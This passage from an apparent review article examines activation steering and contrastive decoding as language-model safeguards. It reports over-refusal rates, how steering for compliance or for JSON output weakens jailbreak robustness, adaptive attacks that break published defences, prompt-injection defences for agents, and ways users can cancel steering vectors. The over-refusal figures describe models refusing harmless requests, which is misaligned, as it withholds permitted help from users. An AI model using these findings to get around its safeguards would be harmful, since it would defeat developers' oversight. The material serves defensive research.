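O'Brien and colleagues didn't test contrastive decoding or difference-in-means vectors. A study by Si and colleagues, published in April 2026, allows a more direct comparison. They reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods and found that few measured over-refusal or how much computation the methods required. They then ran eight methods on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, using the same tests of safety, truthfulness, social bias, usefulness and resistance to attack.

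The table gives their results for Mistral 7B. GCG and AutoDAN are automated jailbreaks, and any answer without a recognised refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. The refusal vector comes from contrastive activation addition and is applied at layer 13 with α = 2.

| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 55.6% | 78% | 76% | 9% |
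| Safety prompt | 7.8 | 52.1% | 10% | 61% | 23% |
| DoLa (later layers) | 8.2 | 55.6% | 77% | 70.5% | 5% |
| ROSE | 7.2 | 52.4% | 18% | 25.5% | 12% |
| Refusal vector | 5.6 | 55.6% | 39% | 10.5% | 19% |

Si and colleagues conclude that decoding methods have little effect on usefulness, which fits DoLa better than ROSE. DoLa preserved Mistral's conversation score but hardly affected the attacks. ROSE blocked many more attacks but lowered the MT-Bench score by a full point, and the refusal vector lowered it by more than twice as much. SafeDecoding lowered MT-Bench scores less than ROSE or the refusal vector did, but it was tested on different models with a different judge.

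On Llama 3.1 8B, ROSE lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.4% to 28.5%. Most of this loss probably came from adding safety instructions to the question, because a safety prompt without contrast lowered accuracy to 28.4%. On the 70B model, the prompt alone lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 55.7% and ROSE lowered it to 48.8%, so the contrast may have added to the loss there.

ROSE also made the two newer models refuse plainly harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell from 90.5% to 83.0% in the smaller model and from 88% to 70% in the larger one. Si and colleagues suspect that a reversed prompt doesn't easily elicit unsafe answers from Llama 3.1, which would leave ROSE with little to subtract. Some of the drop could also come from refusals whose wording isn't on the phrase list.

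Over-refusal varied just as much by method. Llama 2 7B already refused 40% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A safety prompt raised this to 91%, ROSE left it at 40%, and the refusal vector lowered it to 34%. Slightly more GCG attacks also succeeded with the vector, so it seems not to have increased refusals at all in that model. Safety steering doesn't always cause over-refusal, but a low rate can mean that the steering had no effect.

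Combining methods didn't remove the trade-offs. Si and colleagues tried eight combinations on Llama 2, and none improved both safety and truthfulness while also reducing social bias. The combination they rated best overall used a safety prompt, DoLa and an activation edit for truthfulness. With it, the model refused 83% of the harmless XSTest prompts, twice the unsteered rate, which would make the combination a poor choice for a public chatbot.

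### The price of a second forward pass

The second forward pass (run through the model) that doubled ROSE's time per token also takes memory. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and ROSE needs a separate set for each of its two prompts. Si and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B needed 26 gigabytes to load, and that generating text took about 1.7 more with ROSE and 0.7 more without it. The difference is small compared with the memory needed to load the model, but the stored results grow with the length of the conversation.

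Contrastive decoding was once the faster way to steer a model. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text that GPT-2 itself had written, then used the copy to penalise toxic tokens. This raised the time per token from 0.043 to 0.061 seconds, compared with 0.330 seconds for PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's activations using a toxicity classifier.

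The extra computation applies to every steered token, whereas safety training happens once. The total is especially large for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Adding a precomputed vector avoids nearly all of this computation.

### When steering harms some users more than others

Average scores can hide damage that falls mainly on one group. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was GeDi, a form of contrastive decoding that uses a second, smaller model to reweight tokens. The paper compared non-toxic tweets in African American English with equivalent tweets in what it calls white-aligned English.

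Every method tested for perplexity made tweets harder for the model to predict, and the increase was larger for tweets in African American English than for the comparison tweets. The gap grew with steering strength. Unmodified GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English as on the comparison tweets, and under strong GeDi steering the ratio reached almost 400. Perplexity also rose more on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on these tweets, compared with 2.1 on ordinary non-toxic tweets.

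Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those from unmodified GPT-2. Quality fell more on the African American English prompts, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labels on the training comments. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many truly toxic comments name the minorities they attack. As a result, harmless features of language are more common in the toxic set. Suppose African American English makes up 30% of the comments labelled toxic and 10% of the others. A difference in means will then contain the toxicity direction plus 0.2 times the difference between the dialects. Steering away from "toxicity" will also steer away from the dialect, and a higher α will increase both effects. Contrastive decoding has the same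 weakness, because a model trained on the toxic set gives higher probability to the dialect's words, and the subtraction then penalises them.

Ordinary fine-tuning and filtering caused similar harm in this study, so steering is not the root cause. Newer evidence suggests that better contrast data can reverse the effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used activation steering to reduce bias against the dialect in six models. Steering worked better than prompting or fine-tuning on every bias measure and largely preserved fluency in standard American English. Three native speakers compared continuations without knowing which were steered, and they chose the steered one as the better match for the dialect 73% of the time. Some bias remained in all six models.

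Steering can also do more damage in languages other than English, which a developer who checks only English answers could easily miss. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards various concepts in English, then tested the same interventions on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering with the difference in means had almost the same effect on the target concept, but the average loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points on a two-point scale, and the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. When the steering instruction was in the prompt instead, the loss of fluency stayed at about 0.01 to 0.02.

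### Why some studies find little damage

Other studies report only small losses. According to Braun, contrastive activation addition lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points in its original tests, at strengths of 1 and −1. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, typically changed by less than 5% across six models. Activation capping left performance on four benchmarks intact.

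Studies disagree partly because they steer at different strengths. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the model's MMLU score fell by 10 points at clamp 10 and by 33 at clamp 12, so a study that stopped at 10 would have found a much smaller loss. Capping also intervenes less often, because it changes activations only when they fall below a minimum, while a clamp or a fixed vector acts on every input.

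The loss of fluency and ability also depends on how many tokens are steered. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), competing methods kept reasonable MMLU scores when researchers steered only the last token of the prompt. When they applied the best settings of those methods to all tokens, the models broke down and produced fragments of web addresses. A result from steering one token is therefore weak evidence about a safeguard that has to stay on throughout a conversation.

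Tests can also miss the damage from steering. A multiple-choice question often needs only one token, while in a long answer the model builds on each distorted token. *Steering at the Source* found that losses in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict when coherence would collapse. One of the six models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* scored 22% on MMLU before any steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly show a loss of ability.

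Open-ended tests tend to show larger losses. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steered answers were about half as relevant to the question.

The side effects also depend on the model. *Chain of Risk* (2026) steered reasoning models towards safer behaviour. A 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family produced about 41% fewer unsafe outputs and lost 1.8 points on average across three ability benchmarks. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero also became much safer, but its losses were larger, especially in mathematics and general knowledge.

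In the broadest comparison so far, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and combined 11 side effects, covering fluency, ability, bias, truthfulness and refusals, into one score. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect, and methods that learned their intervention through training usually balanced the two better than simple differences in means. Some activation methods had stronger effects than a well-written prompt, but all of those also caused more side effects. Developers still have a reason to use them when prompting isn't enough. Most of the experiment concerned general concepts, so the balance could be different for refusals or other safety behaviours.

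## Does steering make a model easier to jailbreak?

Steering a model to be more helpful can make it much easier to jailbreak, even if it still refuses plainly worded harmful requests. Steering a model towards refusal blocks many known jailbreaks, but few researchers have tested it against attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

### Steering against over-refusal

When Goyal and Daumé steered Llama 3.1 8B to reduce over-refusal, the share of jailbreak prompts it handled safely roughly halved. This was one of 20 such experiments, which covered four models and five steering methods. Two of the methods, difference in means and a linear probe, compute the steering vector from activations alone. The probe is a simple classifier whose weights serve as the vector. Two others, a supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1, train the vector to make example answers more likely. The fifth method,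 partial orthogonalisation, is meant to separate over-refusal from genuine refusal before steering.

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity covers behaviour close to the target, in this case the refusal of 100 plainly harmful requests. Robust specificity means that the model continues to refuse these requests when conditions change. They tested this by putting each of 25 known jailbreak texts before each of the 100 requests, for a total of 2,500 prompts.

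The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely, with and without difference-in-means steering. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

| Model | Plain, unsteered | Plain, steered | Jailbreak, unsteered | Jailbreak, steered | Relative loss under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 93% | 55% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 86% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
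| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 87% | 92% | 77% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | 96% | 60% | 44% | 27% |

Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 percentage points of jailbreak robustness, which is 51% of the 55% it started with. Goyal and Daumé report that steering lowered this model's robustness by 35% to 55%, depending on the method. Those are relative losses, and the absolute losses were 19 to 30 points.

The choice of measure also affects which model looks worst. Llama 3.2 3B has the smallest relative loss in the table because 92% of its answers were safe to begin with. But its share of unsafe answers almost tripled, from 8% to 23%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 45% to 73%. A developer who counts harmful answers would find the smaller model's result just as worrying.

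Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. On plain harmful requests, the change in safety ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5, and only four of the losses were statistically significant. Fluency and benchmark scores mostly stayed stable. The main exception was the supervised vector in Qwen, which cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. General damage to the models therefore can't explain most of the lost robustness.

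More effective steering tended to do more harm. In every model, the method that most increased compliance with harmless questions also caused the largest loss under jailbreaks, counting ties on both measures.

Goyal and Daumé had already tried to prevent this by including harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of wanted behaviour when they computed the vectors behind these figures. For difference-in-means steering of Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was 28 points with or without this precaution. The precaution reduced the loss more for the supervised vector, but in three of the four models it also removed about half or more of that vector's gain in compliance. Partial orthogonalisation, which is designed to protect genuine refusal, still produced a 25-point loss in Llama 3.1 8B.

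The exact losses depend on the 25 jailbreak texts, since all 2,500 prompts reuse them. Goyal and Daumé also didn't adapt the texts to the steered models, so an attacker who did could probably jailbreak the models more often.

Steering models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory exposed a similar weakness. When the text contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B had learned, the model gave the text's answer to 52% of questions with difference-in-means steering, up from 35%. Its accuracy without any text hardly changed. But when the text was on a related topic but didn't answer the question, such as a sentence about another year's basketball championship, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Steering made the model more likely to use a text, but no better at recognizing whether the text answered the question.

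### Why plain requests don't reveal the problem

Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations at each prompt's last token to find out why refusals persisted in one test but not in the other. The plot used the two directions along which the activations varied most. Harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Steering for compliance pushes activations towards the harmless side, so it can move these disguised requests there too.

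As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's projection on the refusal direction is above 3. A plain harmful request has a projection of 8, a harmless question that sounds dangerous has 3.5, and a harmful request with jailbreak text has 3.2. Steering lowers all three by 1. The harmless question drops to 2.5, so the model answers it, as the developer intended. The plain harmful request drops to 7, and the model still refuses it. But the jailbreak prompt drops to 2.2, and the model now complies. Weaker steering wouldn't help, because any reduction large enough to make the model answer the harmless question also makes it answer the jailbreak prompt.

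In this example, a test with only plain harmful requests would show no loss of safety, even though steering has removed the whole margin that protected the model from the jailbreak.

However, the overlap may not be complete. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. Simple classifiers could use activations from the middle and later layers to distinguish harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly. Jailbreak prompts can lie close to harmless ones along one direction and far from them along another. A fixed vector can't use that difference because it changes every input in the same way, but a defence that responds to each input might.

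### Vectors computed from harmless data

Developers may not think of a steering vector as a safety risk if they made it without harmful examples. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One made models more compliant, and the other made them write in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

The attacker in these experiments is an ordinary user who can send prompts and read the answers. The developer controls the steering, and the attacker can't see or change it.

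Both vectors had their intended effects. On 100 harmless instructions, compliance steering reduced refusals from 9% to 6% in Llama 2, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 and from 18% to 1% in Gemma. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 13, 6 and 12 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues had chosen the strength of compliance steering so that the quality of ordinary answers didn't fall.

They then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, without any jailbreak. Compliance steering raised the attack success rate for Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%. Before steering, the model had refused only two of 100 harmless instructions, so the possible gain in helpfulness was far too small to justify that increase. JSON steering raised the rate for Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%, although the vector had nothing to do with safety. The comparison is between steered and unsteered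 models, so it doesn't show whether asking for JSON in the prompt would have done similar harm.

The steered models also did worse against CoP, an automated attack that keeps revising its prompts based on the model's answers. Its success rate against Llama 2 was 77% without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. In a separate run on Llama 3, compliance steering raised CoP's success rate from 73% to 93%.

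Xiong and colleagues call steering a force multiplier for jailbreaks, but it raised Llama 3's rate of harmful compliance by more percentage points without a jailbreak than with CoP, partly because CoP's success rate was already high. Their evidence from two other adaptive attacks is weaker. On 50 requests to Llama 2, compliance steering raised the success rate of PAIR from 10% to 20% and that of TAP from 20% to 34%, while JSON steering raised them to 14% and 26%. Each increase amounts to between two and seven extra successes, and chance could explain any one of them.

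On a second set of harmful requests, the measured size of the effect depended on the judge. Compliance steering cut Llama 3's refusals from 25% to 11% when one automatic judge scored the responses, and from 86% to 30% when another did. The two judges gave very different refusal rates for the unsteered model, but both showed a large drop with steering.

Plain refusals collapsed here but mostly survived in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, likely because the two teams chose the steering strength differently. Goyal and Daumé chose settings that kept compliance with harmful requests low on a validation set, and steered at one layer and one token position. Xiong and colleagues tuned compliance steering for the quality of ordinary answers and applied it at nine layers. Checking harmful requests during tuning seems to protect plain refusals, though not resistance to jailbreaks.

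Xiong and colleagues also computed the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless requests paired with helpful answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. On Llama 3, CoP succeeded 76% of the time with this vector, close to the 73% without steering. But the vector reduced refusals of harmless instructions only from 2% to 1%, so it's hard to tell whether it steered more selectively or just more weakly.

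Even steering in a random direction can weaken a model's refusals if the steering is strong enough. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with random vectors at high strength. Averaged over 1,000 vectors and 100 harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 17% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B did so 10% of the time.

### What changes in the first few tokens

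Xiong and colleagues think that steering weakens refusals mainly by changing how an answer begins. They build on earlier research suggesting that safety training affects the first few tokens much more than the rest. The probability of a whole answer has two parts:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request and opening)

If steering makes "Sure" a more likely opening than "Sorry", a harmful answer becomes the natural way to continue.

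To test this, the researchers used 125 harmful answers written by another model, along with answers to harmless instructions. At each token, they compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered versions of a model gave to the possible next tokens. They measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the same token. If one model gives "Sorry" 90% and "Sure" 10%, and the other gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. If one model later gives two possible words 95% and 5%, and the other gives them 94% and 6%, the divergence is only about 0.001.

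In Llama 3 and Gemma, the divergence was highest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off. JSON steering produced the same pattern, perhaps because having to start with a bracket prevents the model from opening with an apology.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Even an unsteered model is likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started, so the steered and unsteered models would agree on the later tokens no matter what had weakened the refusal. A more direct test would be to steer only the opening in one experiment and only the later tokens in another.

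Xiong and colleagues also looked at how steering moves the activations of harmful prompts. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, compliance steering put 60.8% of them on the harmless side of a dividing line, and JSON steering put 58.2% there. But compliance steering cut Llama 3's refusals from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering cut them only to 83%, as scored by the same judge. The map is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost, and Xiong and colleagues describe it as a qualitative illustration.

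### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

When steering is meant to protect a model, test results depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. In a fixed attack, researchers test the defence on a set list of prompts, such as harmful questions or jailbreaks that worked on other models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries prompts on the defended model and uses the results to improve them. The attacker may also know how the defence works. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for example, re-tests an activation-based defence against an attacker with full access to the defence's directions and detection thresholds.

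The original tests of ROSE, adversarial contrastive decoding and activation capping all used fixed attacks. Jain and colleagues' tests of negative prompts for images did too, as did the comparison by Dang and colleagues in which AdaSteer blocked most jailbreaks. Showing that a defence stops existing attacks has some value, since many would-be attackers will only copy a prompt from the internet, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence would stop a skilled attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two defences based on prompts let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

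None of the 12 defences steers a model at inference time. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's internal activations through training, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it every time. Steering could be more robust, but given these results, tests with fixed attacks are not enough to assume that it is.

Nasr and colleagues also organised a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. A defence that withstands one automated attack may therefore fail against people.

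### Adaptive tests of steering defences

A few researchers have run adaptive tests on their own steering defences. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained steering designed to push harmful requests towards refusal and leave harmless ones almost unchanged. They first tested it on seven known kinds of jailbreak, built around 100 harmful questions. It blocked an average of 92% of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 97% on Qwen2.5 7B and 98% on Gemma 2 9B. A plain refusal vector added to every input blocked 99% to 100%, but with it Llama answered only 4% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

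In an adaptive test where the attacker had access to the model's internals, the plain refusal vector blocked only 79.5% of attacks, while AlphaSteer blocked 95.5%. The plain vector had blocked almost all of the known jailbreaks, which shows how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's strength. AlphaSteer's result is encouraging, but the attack was fairly weak, since even the undefended model blocked 57.5% of attempts.

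Wei and colleagues report a similarly small loss for their defence of models that accept images. Adding an image can make these models comply with a harmful request they would otherwise refuse. Their method, JRS-Rem, compares activations with and without the image, then removes the part of the difference that points from refused requests towards successful jailbreaks. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, attacks succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 12% with it. When the attacker knew about the defence, the rate was at most 14%. The test used 100 examples and one small model.

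The most detailed adaptive test concerns a related threat, indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent follows them when it reads it for a user. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a steering vector from the activations of all the text an agent receives from its tools. The vector represents the tendency to treat text as an instruction. The steering is always on, so it doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool.

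On 180 fixed cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, steering cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 7.9% in gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9% to 7.2% in Qwen3 30B. The steered agents completed about 94% as many ordinary tasks as the unsteered ones. Russinovich also replayed 2,052 attacks based on texts that had succeeded in an earlier human competition. Steering reduced the number that worked on gpt-oss-20b from 128 to zero. The people who wrote those texts had never faced this defence, so the replay also doesn't test attacks adapted to it.

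Russinovich ran an adaptive test using a program that rewrites each attack over six rounds in response to the defended agent. The table shows the program's success rates.

| Model | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 73% | 18.8% |

Steering removed about three quarters of the successful attacks, while defences that only reworded the prompt largely failed. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on gpt-oss-20b needed no adaptation, because the program's starting texts already worked 14.7% of the time. It's unclear how many attacks would succeed with more than six rounds.

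Steering was much less effective against attackers who only wanted to change a detail of an action the agent was going to take anyway, such as the recipient of a payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings in each of 18 cases on gpt-oss-20b. Steering reduced the success rate of a single wording from 71% to 30%. But at least one wording still worked in 13 of the 18 cases, compared with all 18 without steering, so steering gives little protection against an attacker who can try all 24.

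Russinovich suggests two reasons for this weakness. First, the most successful wordings were bland corrections, whereas the vector came largely from examples in an authoritative tone. Second, the agent seems to settle on the false detail only when writing it down, so changing how it reads the text may come too early. Steering the agent while it wrote didn't solve the problem either.

In another test, an automated attack that had the exact steering vector and strength succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. This suggests that the defence doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret. But the attack used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly with text.

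Fine-tuning protected details better than steering did. A model trained with SecAlign failed in 1 of the 18 cases. This result also warrants caution, because Nasr and colleagues used a different attack to break a related trained defence, MetaSecAlign, in 96% of cases.

In all three studies, the people who built the defence also ran the adaptive attack, so they had less reason than an outsider to keep trying until an attack succeeded. The results show that steering can withstand some adaptive attacks, but they don't yet show that it is more robust than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

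### Why protecting the opening isn't enough

If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, a defence can target those tokens too. SafeDecoding, for example, steers only the first two tokens, and the model generates the rest normally.

Suppose such a defence makes a model start 95% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. If the model then complies after only 2% of those refusals, at most about 7% of its answers will be harmful. If a jailbreak gets it to comply after half of them, the share could reach about 53%, even though 95% of its answers still start with a refusal.

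Even with SafeDecoding, models refused and then complied in some answers. Korznikov and colleagues saw a steered Llama 3.1 8B begin with a disclaimer and then carry out the request, and Wei and colleagues found that many successful jailbreaks of image-reading models contained warnings about harm or illegality. An attacker who knows that a defence covers only the opening can therefore target the point where the steering stops.

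Steering the whole answer closes this gap but loses the speed or fluency that short interventions preserve. Another option is to check the finished text separately, which would also catch answers that turn harmful halfway through.

### Who controls the steering

All these defences assume that the developer runs the model and the attacker can only supply text. Even in Russinovich's strictest test, where the attacker knew the weights, the steering vector and its strength, someone else ran the agent, so the attacker couldn't switch the steering off.

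A company that lets customers choose their own steering gives up some of this control. Korznikov and colleagues obtained harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B through a public service that allows this, using a feature that seemed unrelated to safety. Such a company would need to test combinations of steering and harmful requests, which is much harder than checking a few vectors of its own.

Attackers who can steer the model themselves may also defeat a defence based on steering. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking one such defence, AdaSteer, in this setting.

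Once users have the weights, inference-time steering protects nothing, because they can leave out the steering code. Even if they received only a steered version of the program, they could cancel an added vector by subtracting it again:

(h + αv) − αv = h

Building the steering into the weights would remove the need for separate code, but users could still edit those weights or steer the model in the opposite direction. Ordinary safety training has a similar weakness, as Arditi and colleagues showed by erasing the refusal direction. But safety training stays in place when users download a model and run it unchanged, whereas inference-time steering is absent unless they add it.

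## What else changes when one behaviour is steered, and can it be predicted?

Steering a model to comply more or to write JSON can make it easier to jailbreak, and steering can change other behaviours too. A vector meant to reduce false statements might also make a model more flattering or shift its political opinions, and a developer who tests only accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't notice. Nobody can test every behaviour, so researchers have also tried to predict which ones will change.

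### Side effects across nine areas of safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) combined 18 datasets into a benchmark covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five methods. Two remove a difference-in-means direction from the activations, one of them with Marshall and colleagues' affine correction. A third is contrastive activation addition. The other two add a direction found by principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which data vary most.

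They used each method for five purposes: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, to reduce two kinds of hallucination (misusing a supplied text and inventing facts), and to reduce two kinds of bias (stereotyped answers and agreement with toxic statements). They chose the layer and strength by searching on validation data, rejecting any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled when the target was refusal or hallucination.

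To summarise the side effects, Siu and colleagues calculate what they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the untargeted datasets)

Suppose steering changes the scores on three untargeted datasets by +2, −2 and −10 points. The squares are 4, 4 and 100, their average is 36, and the entanglement is the square root of that, 6. A plain average would give −3.3, because the gain would cancel one of the losses. Squaring prevents this, but it also makes an improvement count as much as a loss of the same size. High entanglement therefore means that a model's behaviour changed a lot, which doesn't necessarily make the model less safe.

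Social behaviour and normative judgement changed most. The social tests measure sycophancy, favouritism towards certain brands, claims to have human traits and attempts to prolong a conversation. Normative judgement covers moral dilemmas and political opinions. Entanglement in these two areas was above 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other models, but it stayed below 2 points for reasoning in every model.

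Part of this contrast may come from the tests. The reasoning questions need only single-letter answers, a format that often misses damage, while the social tests score up to 64 tokens of free text. Each social test also has only about 110 prompts, so one changed answer moves its score by almost a point. But scores still moved on the moral and political questions, which also offered fixed choices, so the format can't explain the whole contrast.

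The refusal experiments removed refusals, as a jailbreak does, and this consistently made models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. These results don't show that a defence which adds refusals would make a model less sycophantic. Siu and colleagues didn't test this, arguing that adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse everything and that the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. However, the milder refusal steering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments didn't lead to blanket refusal, so testing the effects of adding refusals seems feasible.

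The hallucination and bias experiments are more informative about safeguards because they steered in the direction a developer would want, but some of their side effects were still harmful. Steering Llama to stay faithful to a supplied text left it partly jailbroken, much more biased and worse at moral dilemmas, even when the software steered only inputs that a test had flagged. Reducing hallucination also shifted political opinions by up to 25 points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model. Bias steering closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet it changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen.

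The side effects also depended on the method. When the goal was to stop Llama inventing facts, one method based on principal components also made the model more faithful to supplied texts, while contrastive activation addition made it less faithful. A developer who replaces one vector with another for the same purpose therefore has to repeat the safety tests.

### Measuring how 67 behaviours affect one another

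Five targets are too few to show how behaviours are connected in general. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, drew up a list of 67, ranging from empathy and humour to careful coding and strict refusal. They measured the effect of steering one behaviour on all the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B:

1. For each behaviour, they computed a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, one version bringing out the behaviour and the other suppressing it.
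2. They found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent. Perplexity could rise by at most 20%, and the text could not become too repetitive.
3. The steered model answered 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, four times at each strength. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions.
4. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, in most cases from 1 to 4.
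5. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt and averaged the slopes. Multiplying the average slope by the width of the range gave the total change in score.

For example, if the average empathy score rises steadily from 2.0 at the lowest steering strength to 2.4 at the highest, the effect is +0.4. The full experiment needed about 128,000 answers per model. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Ong and colleagues included only these vectors in the analysis, but measured their effects on every behaviour in the list.

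Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest changed it by more than one point. For instance, steering Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for initiative by 1.09. Vectors pointing in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects did not come from simply disturbing the model.

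A single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Terse answers are short and punchy with nothing extra, while elaborate ones offer unrequested suggestions, give examples and build up explanations in stages. Steering for many apparently unrelated qualities therefore also shifts a model along this range. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern involves more than length.

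This pattern is less useful for predicting changes in safety. It accounted for roughly 70% of the squared size of all significant side effects, but for side effects on four core safety behaviours, it accounted for only about 42% in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. A developer could notice that a steered Gemma model had become wordier and still have little idea whether it had become more or less cautious.

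Two behaviours could also affect each other in opposite directions. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. This happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, and nearly all of these cases held up in a stricter statistical test.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second judge from another company's model family largely agreed with the first (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, agreement met the preset standard for only four, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than any single effect.

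### Why behaviours change together

Siu and colleagues suggest that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition, so different concepts have to share parts of the same activation space. Moving activations along one concept's direction would then disturb other concepts. Siu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

Training documents can also link two behaviours. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 invented documents about each of several fictional characters, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on science explanations in the rubber-duck style, with no mention of friendship, and the models began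 urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of test answers. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents.

These links can form chains. When other documents described a character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, fine-tuning Qwen3.5 9B on the rubber-duck style alone led it to recommend whisky in 64% of test answers, even though no document had mentioned that style and whisky together.

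Activation steering could also bring out the linked behaviour, without the second round of fine-tuning. So could a system prompt asking only for the first behaviour, which brought out the second in about half of the answers. Hahm and colleagues planted these links deliberately, and it is unclear how many similar ones ordinary training data creates. If there are many, they would help explain why the same kind of steering moved one model to the left and another to the right.

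### Overlap with the refusal direction

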